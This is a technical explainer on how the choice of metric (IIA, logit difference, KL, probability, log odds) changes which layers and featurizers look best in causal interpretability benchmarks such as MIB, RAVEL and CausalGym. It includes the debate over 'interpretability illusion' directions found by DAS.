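| Position of the right choice | Same as above | Same as above | F | C |
| Continent | "Paris is in the continent of" | "Tokyo is in the continent of" | Asia | Asia |
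| Continent | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Tokyo speak" | Japanese | Asia |
| Carry digit | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 77 | 32 |

The swap succeeds automatically whenever the hypothesis predicts the counterfactual prompt's answer. MIB's city task has no pairs like the one in the third row, because its counterfactual prompts either ask about a different attribute or come from Wikipedia. For the country variable in Gemma 2, full-vector patching at the last token therefore does poorly in the later layers when the counterfactual asks about another attribute. DAS reaches a high IIA on the same pairs in layers 18 and 19. DAS scores follow a similar pattern with Wikipedia sentences but are generally lower.

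*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sweeps across layers, swapping the whole residual stream vector at the position where the model makes its prediction and using the counterfactual's own answer as the expected output. IIA is 0 in layers 0 to 2 and reaches 0.92–0.98 at the best layer in models with more than 160 million parameters. This peak is about equal to each model's accuracy without patching, which the last layer would match by construction. The peak's height is therefore not very informative. The layer where IIA starts to rise is more useful because it shows when information about the answer reaches the prediction position.

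### Reading the multiple-choice heat maps

Mueller and colleagues also publish heat maps of IIA for each layer of Gemma 2 at two token positions: the letter of the correct choice and the last token of the prompt. The maps use only the pairs that separate the two variables, meaning those in which both the order of the choices and their letters change.

DAS finds a representation of the right choice's position in the middle layers, first at the letter's token and then at the last token. This order fits the hypothesis that the model finds the position before it looks up the letter. Reporting only the best layer would leave out this movement between tokens.

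DAS succeeds at nearly every layer for the answer letter. On the colour questions, its best layer scores 97% and the average over layers is 95%. The test set is too small for a two-point gap to show that any one layer is best.

High scores in early and late layers probably have different causes. In an early layer, the vector at the right choice's letter may contain little besides the letter itself. Swapping the letter there is like relabelling that choice in the prompt, and the model will answer with the new label even if that vector has no information about which choice is right. In a late layer, the vector at the last token already contains the output. So a high score in either place is weak evidence about where the model selects the answer.

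A variable can remain in the residual stream for many layers after the model has computed it, so the first layer with a high score is usually a better guide to where the computation happens than the layer with the highest score. The first high-scoring layer is still an imperfect guide, because the model may have computed the variable earlier at a token position that the researcher didn't test.

### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2 XL

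The metric can also change which token position looks most important. Zhang and Nanda found this when they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about Kinkakuji Temple. In each experiment, they restored the outputs of the feedforward blocks in five adjacent layers at one token position.

For each metric, the study added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject's name, then divided this total by the total for the name's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means that patching had more total effect at the last token.

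| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token scores higher than the middle tokens on probability but lower on logit difference. With a replacement subject, the last token scores higher on both metrics, though only slightly on logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that probability also gave the last token more weight when they patched three or ten layers at a time, and in another model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

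The softmax probably explains much of the difference. On these prompts, the right answer leads the other subject's answer by 6.85 logits on average. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possible answers and that replacing the subject reverses the gap. A patch that recovers 20% of the logit difference then raises the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 1.6%, while a patch that recovers 40% raises it to 20%. Here, doubling the effect in logits multiplies the effect on probability by about 13, so measuring probability exaggerates the lead of the strongest sites.

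These ratios rank token positions by their effects summed over all layers, so they don't show which layer matters most. They can still influence the choice of layer if a researcher uses them to pick a position and then compares layers only at that position.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed the influential hypothesis that models recall facts in the feedforward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Their experiments used random noise and measured probability. Zhang and Nanda's ratios weaken the case for the last token, but they don't show that the model recalls the fact at the middle tokens instead.

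The choice of layer depended more on how the prompt was corrupted than on the metric. With five layers patched at a time at the last subject token, random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the subject produced a much weaker peak on both metrics. Patching one layer at a time produced no strong peak in the middle layers on either metric, with either kind of corruption.

Zhang and Nanda did find a metric that sharpens a peak considerably. In a study of arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had proposed averaging the relative changes in the probabilities of two answers:

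$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(r)-p_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}{p_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}+\frac{p_{\text{corrupted}}(r')-p_{\text{patched}}(r')}{p_{\text{patched}}(r')}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the original sum and $r'$ is the answer to the corrupted one. Replacing the numbers in the sum usually leaves the probability of $r$ tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers. If that probability is 0.01%, a patch that raises it to 0.5% scores 49 on the first fraction, and one that raises it to 1% scores 99. The layers look far apart on a plot although the probabilities differ by only half a percentage point. Zhang and Nanda found an "extremely pronounced peak" in GPT-J with this metric.

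### When the choice makes little difference

When two answers have nearly all the probability, the effect of a patch on one prompt can be described by a single number, the gap between their logits. As the gap moves towards its counterfactual value, recovery and the counterfactual answer's probability rise, and the KL divergence from the counterfactual run falls. IIA changes from 0 to 1 when the gap changes sign. On a single prompt, the metrics can therefore rank two layers in opposite orders only if one of the patches moves the gap past its counterfactual value, although IIA may score the layers equally.

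Average recovery and IIA can rank layers in opposite orders over many prompts. Suppose the unpatched gaps are equal and opposite, as with Paris and Tokyo. Patching one layer closes 45% of the distance on every prompt, while patching another closes all of it on 40% of prompts and none of it on the rest. The first layer has the higher average recovery (0.45 against 0.40), but the second has the higher IIA (40% against 0%). Effects on other tokens, or on prompts about other attributes, can also make metrics disagree.

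*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares logit difference with a directional version of KL. The paper studies how models respond to a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case whether it refuses a request. In the terms used for patching so far, directional KL is

$$\text{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{patched}) - \text{KL}(\text{counterfactual} \,\|\, \text{patched})$$

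The score is higher when the patched output is further from the base run and closer to the counterfactual run. The paper reports that its results differ only marginally from those of logit difference, which remains the paper's main metric.

A short calculation shows why we should often expect this. If $b_i$ and $c_i$ are token $i$'s probabilities in the base and counterfactual runs, and $z_i$ is its logit after patching, then the softmax totals cancel and

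$$\text{directional KL} = \text{constant} + \sum_i (c_i - b_i)\, z_i$$

In the Paris example, Africa has the same probability in both unpatched runs, so it drops out of the sum. The constant is zero, and the score is 0.96 times the gap between Asia and Europe, which gives −0.19 at layer A and 0.19 at layer B. Layer B scores higher, as it does on recovery, whereas layer A was better on ordinary KL from the counterfactual run. When each prompt has one dominant answer, directional KL is almost a rescaled logit difference, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

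Large effects also tend to appear under every metric. Zhang and Nanda studied a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings and found that two attention heads in its last layer usually had the largest effects. Logit difference, probability and KL all detected both heads, with either kind of corruption. Smaller effects were less consistent: when Zhang and Nanda replaced a word in the prompt, logit difference also detected three heads in the first layer, while the other two metrics detected none there. The choice of metric would therefore affect whether a researcher reports a role for the first layer.

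When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in the indirect object task, logit difference and KL detected the same seven heads in GPT-2 Small. But when they used random noise on Greater-Than, where the model must choose a later year, one head in layer 6 appeared harmful by logit difference and helpful by probability and KL. This head illustrates why they regard the noise results on that task as unreliable.

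*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader case of agreement. It compares base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. For components in the later layers, it measures either the KL divergence from the tuned model's output or a projection onto a vector that represents the instruction, and finds "qualitatively similar patterns" with both.

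The agreement is less surprising because they kept only six tasks, all ones where adding the vector reliably restored the behaviour, so movement along it was likely to coincide with a change in the output. Their maps also rank individual attention heads and neurons, so the result is only indirect evidence about which layer holds a causal variable.

The type of intervention made a larger difference in the same experiments. When Sun and colleagues scored components by similarity to the instruction vector, patching activations picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers. Replacing a component's weights with those of the tuned model picked out more neurons in the early layers. They interpret the early neurons as candidate sources of the instruction signal and the middle heads as gathering and routing it.

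Vector similarity and KL aren't always interchangeable. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) uses scores to choose layers when combining a small student model with a larger teacher. Choosing layers by KL gave significantly better results than choosing them by the cosine similarity of the two models' last-layer vectors. On text generation, the similarity method did about as well as KL or worse. Two vectors can point in similar directions and still differ in the small components that determine the next token.

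### Ties and very small effects

Metrics can also show different patterns across layers when a patch hardly changes the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies whether a model uses its estimate of a conversation partner's expertise. It patches 48 pairs at each candidate layer and compares the outputs with those of the unpatched runs. The share of the five most probable next tokens that stay the same falls gradually, from 0.97 in the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. The change in the direction of the final-layer vector stays flat at first, then rises sharply from layer 8. The KL divergence is only about $10^{-8}$, so the paper omits it from its plots.

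By a standard bound, a KL divergence of $10^{-8}$ means that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.007 percentage points, so the changes in the top five must involve tokens with negligible or nearly equal probabilities. The sharp rise at layer 8 may mark a real change in how the patch spreads through the model, but that change has almost no effect on the next token.

When several layers have an IIA of 100%, IIA can't rank them. Recovery can break the tie, but a larger value isn't necessarily better. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 1,103 cases in which DAS, trained with cross-entropy, had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In more than 300 of them, both interventions gave the predicted answer on every test pair, so accuracy couldn't reveal the difference. Choosing the layer with the largest recovery might therefore select the one where training pushes the effect of DAS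 furthest beyond that of swapping the whole state.

IIA can also be perfect at a layer unrelated to the variable. In the indirect object task, reversing the repeated name's identity should reduce the correct name's logit lead without changing the answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that making no intervention therefore gives an IIA of 100% for identity, compared with 33.3% for position. In a sweep over layers, every site that doesn't affect the model's output would look like a perfect representation of the name's identity. A score based on the logits can detect whether the lead has shrunk by the predicted amount.

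## How the metric changes which featurizer looks best

Huang and colleagues compared seven featurizers on RAVEL's six city attributes, all at layer 16 of Llama2-7B. DAS changed the target attribute most often. MDAS was the best at leaving the other attributes unchanged and had the highest average of the two scores. Which of the two methods ranks higher depends on how much weight the metric gives to side effects.

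### Cause, isolation and their average

The table gives the scores on held-out cities, as percentages averaged over the six attributes. It includes two new methods. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute, and then swaps that subspace. Multi-task DBM (MDBM) adds the isolation loss of MDAS to DBM. The harmonic mean in the last column is not part of RAVEL.

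| Method | Isolation | Cause | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| SAE | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| RLAP | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| DBM | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| MDBM | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| MDAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

DAS is first on Cause but sixth on Isolation, because its swaps disturb another attribute in nearly half of the tests. The isolation loss in MDAS raises Isolation by 38.5 points and lowers Cause by 15.9. MDAS therefore scores higher than DAS overall unless Cause gets more than about 71% of the weight in the combined score. No weighting would put any of the other five methods first.

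The SAE ranks second on Isolation and last on Cause, mostly because its patches change so little. When Huang and colleagues swapped the SAE features for language, the language changed in only 5% of cases, but the features for country scored 70.0% on Cause and 40.4% on Isolation. The SAE's average of 52.8% is close to the 50% scored by making no intervention, so its high Isolation score is not evidence that it separates the attributes well.

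Replacing the plain average of Cause and Isolation with their harmonic mean changes the lower ranks on this task. The SAE drops from fifth place to last and MDBM moves ahead of DAS, while MDAS stays first.

### Other kinds of entity

DAS has the highest Cause score only for cities. For the other four types of entity, PCA does.

| Entity type | Highest Cause | Highest Isolation | Highest average |
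|---|---|---|---|
| City | DAS (73.0) | MDAS (89.8) | MDAS (73.4) |
| Nobel laureate | PCA (50.9) | MDAS (87.6) | MDAS (60.8) |
| Verb | PCA (78.6) | MDAS (90.2) | DAS (51.8) |
| Physical object | PCA (52.9) | MDAS (88.0) | DAS (61.1) |
| Occupation | PCA (41.1) | MDAS (83.4) | MDAS (56.0) |

A researcher who looked only at Cause would choose PCA for four of the five types, but PCA has the lowest Isolation score for all five. Huang and colleagues found that the components they selected for an attribute overlapped heavily with the first few principal components, which capture the most variance. For most attributes, PCA also scored best when they let it swap the largest number of components. PCA was thus replacing much of what distinguishes one entity from another, and its overall RAVEL score of 39.5% is close to the 40.5% for full-vector patching.

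These Cause scores may not be the highest each method could achieve. Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize the average of Cause and Isolation, so they may have passed over settings with a higher Cause score because their Isolation score was too low.

Some of the differences in the averages are also too small to matter. On physical objects, DAS beats MDAS by 0.2 points, and each score comes from a single run. On verbs, DAS has the highest average, 51.8%, but that is barely above the score for making no intervention.

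Nobel laureates are a clearer exception to the usual order. DBM (57.8%) beats DAS (55.5%) on held-out laureates. On held-out prompt templates, RLAP comes second (60.1%) and DAS fifth (46.5%). MDAS leads in both tests. Whether DAS finds better features than DBM or a linear probe therefore depends on the attributes and the kind of generalisation tested.

### The best layer or the average over layers

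On MIB, the ranking of the methods can depend on how researchers summarise scores across layers. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues take the token position with the highest IIA. Each cell below gives the average IIA across layers, followed by the IIA at the best layer.

| Method | Answer letter, science questions, Gemma 2 | Position of the right choice, science questions, Gemma 2 | Position of the right choice, colour questions, Qwen 2.5 |
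|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 / 94 | 76 / 88 | 78 / 100 |
| DBM | 82 / 99 | 63 / 80 | 60 / 99 |
| DBM on PCA features | 78 / 98 | 64 / 81 | 54 / 100 |
| DBM on SAE features | 70 / 89 | 54 / 70 | not tested |
| Full vector | 63 / 100 | 43 / 74 | 49 / 99 |

For the answer letter, full-vector patching ranks last by average score but first by best-layer score, while DAS falls from first to fourth. Full-vector patching automatically gets a perfect score in the last layer, where it copies the counterfactual run's output. DAS can't copy the whole vector because Mueller and colleagues limited it to half of the dimensions for this variable. They trained the DBM masks without a penalty on size, so a mask could include nearly every coordinate and have almost the same effect as full-vector patching. These differences probably explain why DBM reaches 99% and DAS only 94%.

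For the position of the right choice in Qwen 2.5, all four methods score 99% or 100% at their best layer, so best-layer scores are not useful for comparing them. Their averages across layers range from 49% to 78%.

MIB uses IIA to score 18 combinations of task, model and variable. DAS has the highest average across layers in 17 of them, but it has or ties for the highest best-layer score in only 13. In four of the other five, the variable is the answer letter, and full-vector patching has or ties for the highest best-layer score.

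DAS also scores lower than DBM on the carry digit in Gemma 2, both on average (31% against 33%) and at the best layer (35% against 43%). These scores are around chance, so the order means little. In Llama 3.1, DAS scores higher than DBM, both on average (54% against 47%) and at the best layer (65% against 58%). But features that hold the tens digit of the answer would also do well on this test, so DAS may just be better at finding that digit.

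On the indirect object task, which covers a fixed set of attention heads instead of a sweep over layers, DAS has the lowest squared error for both variables.

Averaging over layers has its own bias, because it favors featurizers that score consistently across layers, even where there may be no variable to find. Suppose a model has 26 layers and holds a variable in only 10 of them. A featurizer that scores 100% in those layers and 50% (the score for doing nothing) in the other 16 will average 69%. A featurizer that scores 72% at every layer would rank above it, although it never isolates the variable properly.

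The score at the best layer is suited to testing whether a method can isolate the variable anywhere. Because it is the highest of many noisy scores, it overestimates performance on a small test set such as the 50 colour questions. MIB's public leaderboard ranks methods by scores pooled over layers, token positions and types of counterfactual, so it favours methods that work at many sites.

### Methods trained on the score

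DAS and DBM learn from the outcomes of interventions, and the benchmarks score them on the same kind of outcome. RAVEL shows that results can closely follow the training objective. DAS trains only on the Cause part of the score and scores highest on Cause for cities, while MDAS trains on both parts with equal weight and scores highest on their average.

This advantage is legitimate if the aim is to find features that control the output as the hypothesis predicts. Results on held-out entities and prompts also show that the features generalise beyond the training pairs. But a higher score for DAS than for PCA doesn't show that DAS finds a more natural way to divide up the model's activations, because PCA is fitted without the outcomes. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for judging unsupervised featurizers.

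RAVEL and MIB also train DAS differently, although both use the same name. RAVEL trains plain DAS only on prompts where the answer should change. MIB trains DAS to match whatever the causal hypothesis predicts, which is an unchanged answer when a prompt asks about another attribute. If MIB's training pairs for cities resemble its test pairs, half of which ask about another attribute, then its "DAS" is closer to RAVEL's MDAS. In that case, the finding that DAS is best on MIB's city task would largely agree with the finding that MDAS is best on RAVEL's.

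Comparisons between methods with the same training signal are more informative. On RAVEL's city data, DAS beats DBM by 5.3 points on the average score, and MDAS beats MDBM by 11.6. These gaps support the view that learned directions separate attributes better than the vector's existing coordinates do.

Even these comparisons aren't entirely fair, because DAS has many more trainable parameters than DBM. For Llama2-7B, a DBM mask has 4,096 parameters, one per coordinate, whereas a DAS subspace with 512 directions has about 2.1 million.

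### Sparse autoencoders and the part they fail to reconstruct

MIB gives a fairer test of SAE features than RAVEL does. Mueller and colleagues use intervention outcomes to train separate masks over SAE features, principal components and the vector's plain dimensions, so the three methods differ mainly in their coordinates.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than plain dimensions. Averaged over layers, plain dimensions are ahead by 1 to 14 points in all 16 combinations where they tested both. At the best layer, SAE features are ahead by one point in three of those combinations. The paper also says that SAE features do worst of all apart from full-vector patching, except on the colour questions. The results for cities are another exception, since SAE features average higher than PCA features for all three attributes in both models.

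The verdict on SAEs may depend on what happens to the reconstruction error. Let $f_b$ and $f_c$ be the SAE features of the base and counterfactual vectors, let $W$ be the decoder matrix that turns features back into an activation vector, and let $\varepsilon_b$ be the part of the base vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues simply decode the mixed features, which gives

$$h'_{\text{RAVEL}} = h_b - \varepsilon_b + W\big(m \odot (f_c - f_b)\big)$$

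Mueller and colleagues add the base input's error back, which gives

$$h'_{\text{MIB}} = h_b + W\big(m \odot (f_c - f_b)\big)$$

When the mask selects no features, MIB's version leaves the vector unchanged, but RAVEL's version still removes $\varepsilon_b$. Removing it can change answers that should stay the same, which lowers the Isolation score.

Adding the error back has a cost too. If the mask selects every feature, MIB's version produces

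$$h'_{\text{MIB}} = h_c - \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_b$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the counterfactual vector's own error. Anything that the SAE missed about Paris stays in place, and anything that it missed about Tokyo never arrives. If those errors contain information about the continent, no choice of SAE features can transfer it. The correction therefore protects Isolation but may lower Cause.

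The SAE in RAVEL has Isolation scores of 91–93% for a city's language, latitude, longitude and time zone, even though every patched vector had lost its reconstruction error. The reconstruction must therefore preserve most of what the model knows about the city. The Cause scores for the same four attributes are only 5–21%, but the choice of features is a more likely explanation for this than the lost reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues chose the features using a linear classifier instead of intervention outcomes.

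The SAE's reconstruction error may matter more in MIB. For the answer letter in Gemma 2, a mask over plain dimensions reaches 99% at its best layer on both sets of multiple-choice questions, while a mask over SAE features reaches 89% and 90%. Swapping all the plain dimensions in the last layer copies the counterfactual output exactly, but swapping all the SAE features doesn't, because of the two error terms. The SAE mask's lower accuracy could also come from poor training. Comparing the same mask with and without the error would help separate these explanations.

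The SAEs also differ between the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues trained their own on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, while Mueller and colleagues used two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. A low score may therefore reflect the particular SAE, the method of selecting its features or the treatment of the error, rather than a property of SAEs in general.

*SAEBench* uses a version of the RAVEL test to compare kinds of SAE. It trains a binary mask over each SAE's features to transfer an attribute from one city to another. The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, trained on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

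Matryoshka SAEs scored best on this test. They learn nested sets of features, and each set has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. They do slightly worse than other SAEs on the usual measure, which is how well an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active features. A researcher who chose an SAE by that measure would therefore tend to reject the kind that best separates a city's attributes.

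*SAEBench* does not rely on the RAVEL test alone, because changing a few important features can be enough to change the model's answer even when many other features also carry the concept. It also includes tests that set selected features to zero and check whether a classifier can still detect the concept. An SAE that spreads a concept over hundreds of features could do well on RAVEL and badly on these tests.

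### Log odds and control tasks

A measure based on logits can favour DAS even more strongly than IIA does. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a single direction in a model's activations on 29 tasks, nearly all of them about English grammar. In one task, the base prompt is "The author near the senators" and the counterfactual is "The authors near the senators", so the next word should change from "is" to "are".

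Their score is the log odds-ratio. With $y_b$ as the base answer and $y_c$ as the counterfactual answer,

$$\text{log odds-ratio} = \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_b)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_c)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(y_c)}{p_{\text{patched}}(y_b)}\right)$$

The log of the odds between two answers equals their logit difference, so the score is $d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{base}}$, the numerator of logit-difference recovery. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in the sentence, then averaged over layers and tasks.

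To find out how much of each method's effect came from its ability to force an output, they also created control tasks in which the two answers were the unrelated words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task, calculated before choosing the best position. The table gives the log odds-ratio followed by selectivity for five sizes of the Pythia models.

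| Model size (parameters) | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 | 1.04 / 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 / 2.93 | 3.13 / 3.27 | 2.23 / 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.58 / 2.99 | 3.48 / 4.08 | 3.06 / 3.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 |

A linear probe here means the direction along which a classifier separates two groups, such as singular and plural subjects. Difference in means is the direction from one group's average activation to the other's.

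DAS has by far the highest log odds-ratio at every model size. In the largest model, its score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. The order changes on selectivity, which accounts for the control tasks. The probe leads in every model with 160 million parameters or more, and even the difference in means beats DAS from 1.4 billion parameters upwards.

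The log odds-ratio favours DAS partly because it has no target value, so it keeps rising even when a patch pushes the model further towards the new answer than changing the prompt would. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often overshoots in this way when trained on cross-entropy, the loss Arora and colleagues also used. A squared error from the expected gap would penalise this overshoot.

Selectivity has the opposite bias. The control tasks rename the answers but keep the same two groups of sentences, so a probe or a difference in means should learn about the same direction. DAS trains on the new answers and can find a direction that produces them, so subtracting the control score mainly penalises DAS in practice. A high control score shows that DAS can force arbitrary answers, but it doesn't measure how much of DAS's effect on the real task came from forcing answers. The probe's higher selectivity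 is a reason to distrust the size of the DAS scores, and weaker evidence that the probe found the better direction.

Training on labels didn't guarantee a good score. In the largest model, linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for how activations vary within each group, scored only 0.27, while PCA, which uses no labels, scored 1.81. A random direction scored 0.01.

The choice of method mattered less for finding where the model carries a feature. In two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined closely in the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS had larger effects than the probe, but the methods largely identified the same positions as most important at each layer.

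### Variants of DAS

Later results suggest that plain DAS scores well below the best possible on some MIB tasks. In the 2025 public competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team entered two variants of DAS. One passes the features through a small feedforward network and a tanh function, which limits values to between −1 and 1, and the other uses only the tanh. The table gives IIA for Llama 3.1, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

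| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 | 54 / 65 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 72 / 79 | 53 / 65 |
| DAS with feedforward network and tanh | 83 / 89 | 70 / 78 | 72 / 79 | not entered |

Both variants beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on the city averages and also lead at the best layer. Unlike the comparisons on the answer letter, this result doesn't depend on how one summarises the layers. The gains on the colour questions are at most four points, and the tanh variant does no better than DAS on the carry digit.

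The feedforward network adds little beyond the tanh. Where the team entered both variants, the variants' averages differ by at most three points. Arad and colleagues report that the feedforward network operates only during training. If so, the final test still swaps linear features, and the improvement may come from better training rather than a non-linear representation in the model. They still want further checks that the model uses the learned features.

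*HyperDAS* scores about 94% on RAVEL's occupations, compared with 56.0% for MDAS on held-out occupations. But it uses a different model and searches over token positions, whereas Huang and colleagues patched only the last token of each entity.

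## Whether a high score shows that the model uses the variable there

All four metrics depend only on what the model outputs after an intervention. Two patches that always lead to the same outputs therefore get the same score, even if one changes a quantity the model normally uses and the other acts through a route the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can find directions that act through such unused routes.

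### A patch through an unused pathway

Swapping the value along a direction can change the answer only if that value differs between the base and counterfactual inputs and changing it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from two unrelated directions.

Suppose the site is the hidden activations of a feedforward block, which affect the rest of the model only through a matrix $W$. Let $n$ and $d$ be perpendicular unit vectors.

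- The direction $n$ is disconnected. Its value differs by $\delta$ between the two inputs, but $Wn = 0$, so nothing later in the model can read it.
- The direction $d$ is dormant. Changing its value would affect the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

Patching along $n$ alone has no effect on the output, and neither does patching along $d$ alone. But now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (n + d)/\sqrt{2}$. The two inputs differ by $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(\delta/\sqrt{2})\,v$ to the base activation, and the block's output becomes

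$$W h' = W h_b + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,W v = W h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,W d$$

The disconnected direction supplies the difference between the inputs and the dormant direction supplies the effect.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. An input $x$ gives three hidden units the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0, so only the third carries the number to the output. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, swapping in the third unit's counterfactual value gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so no metric based on outputs can distinguish the two swaps.

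### The feedforward layer and the residual stream

The indirect object task in GPT-2 Small is a real example. Later heads called name movers read the repeated name's position and copy the other name. Earlier research had found that the feedforward block in layer 8 contributes little to the task, yet DAS found a direction there with a sizeable effect on the logits.

The matrix that follows these hidden activations maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions affect nothing later. Makelov and colleagues split the DAS direction into a part inside those dimensions and a part outside them, then patched along each separately. They did the same for two directions in the residual stream after layer 8, one found by DAS and one that most shifts the name movers' attention. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they counted a direction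 as having no effect if it didn't affect three name mover heads. The table gives the fractional decrease in the logit difference.

| Direction | Whole direction | Part that is read | Unread part | Entire component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block, from DAS | 46.7% | 13.5% | 0% | −8% |
| Residual stream, from DAS | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% | 123.6% |
| Residual stream, from attention | 111.5% | 106.5% | 2.2% | 123.6% |

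In the feedforward block, removing the unread part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the original answer. Neither result occurs in the residual stream.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Without a patch, changing the order of the names makes little difference to the feedforward block's output along the direction that the name movers use, but the patch creates a large difference there. In the residual stream, the direction found by DAS has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction derived from attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to it. These tests follow the signal from the components that write it to the components that read it, which an output score can't do.

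Makelov and colleagues expect many feedforward blocks to contain similar directions. If a block lies between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it, the variable is part of the block's input, so the hidden activations will usually vary with it. The block's output matrix can usually also produce the direction that the later component reads. Neither condition depends on what the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer 8 block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A sweep over feedforward blocks could therefore seem to find a variable in every layer between the one that writes it and the one that reads it.

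The same problem affects claims about where models store facts. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by editing the weights of one feedforward block. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate these edits with an intervention along one direction. The intervention lost almost all its effect when they removed its disconnected part. This would explain why ROME succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. An editing method can still use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to alter the model.

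### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as genuine discoveries about how networks distribute information. (Geiger is also a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticise.)

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test based on unread parts can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third unit is clearly the right answer, but the direction along it also has a part that the output ignores. After removing that part, they calculate that patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

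That figure depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, so they rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to make the apparent loss larger, but it makes the output exactly 5, so the good direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because this network has a single output and reads only one direction, and both vectors reduce to that direction. The toy example therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can have an unread part without being spurious. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because several tests support the same conclusion.

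Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The patch in the feedforward block changes only about 4% of answers, which they take as a failure to find anything. On that reading, the low IIA was correct, and the direction looked important only because the logit-difference score gives partial credit.

When Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall, they found patches that did change answers. However, they trained each DAS direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and didn't test it on new inputs. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the counterfactual's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The original paper's other main case, a direction for names, worked on new names and sentence templates but rarely changed the answer, so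 neither case shows a direction that both works on new inputs and often changes answers.

The two groups mostly agree about where the model represents the name's position. Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feedforward activations. Within that layer, IIA was about 11% at the input, 48% at the output of the attention block and 69% at the end, which suggests that attention adds most of the information.

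The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates in the copying network can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the number. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing $x - x + x$, which copies $x$ in two ways. Similarly, the feedforward block in GPT-2 might contain two signals about the name's position that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but find it unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same result. They also assume that attention heads and feedforward blocks are meaningful units, since a rotation that mixed their activations could make the unused pathway look like the real one.

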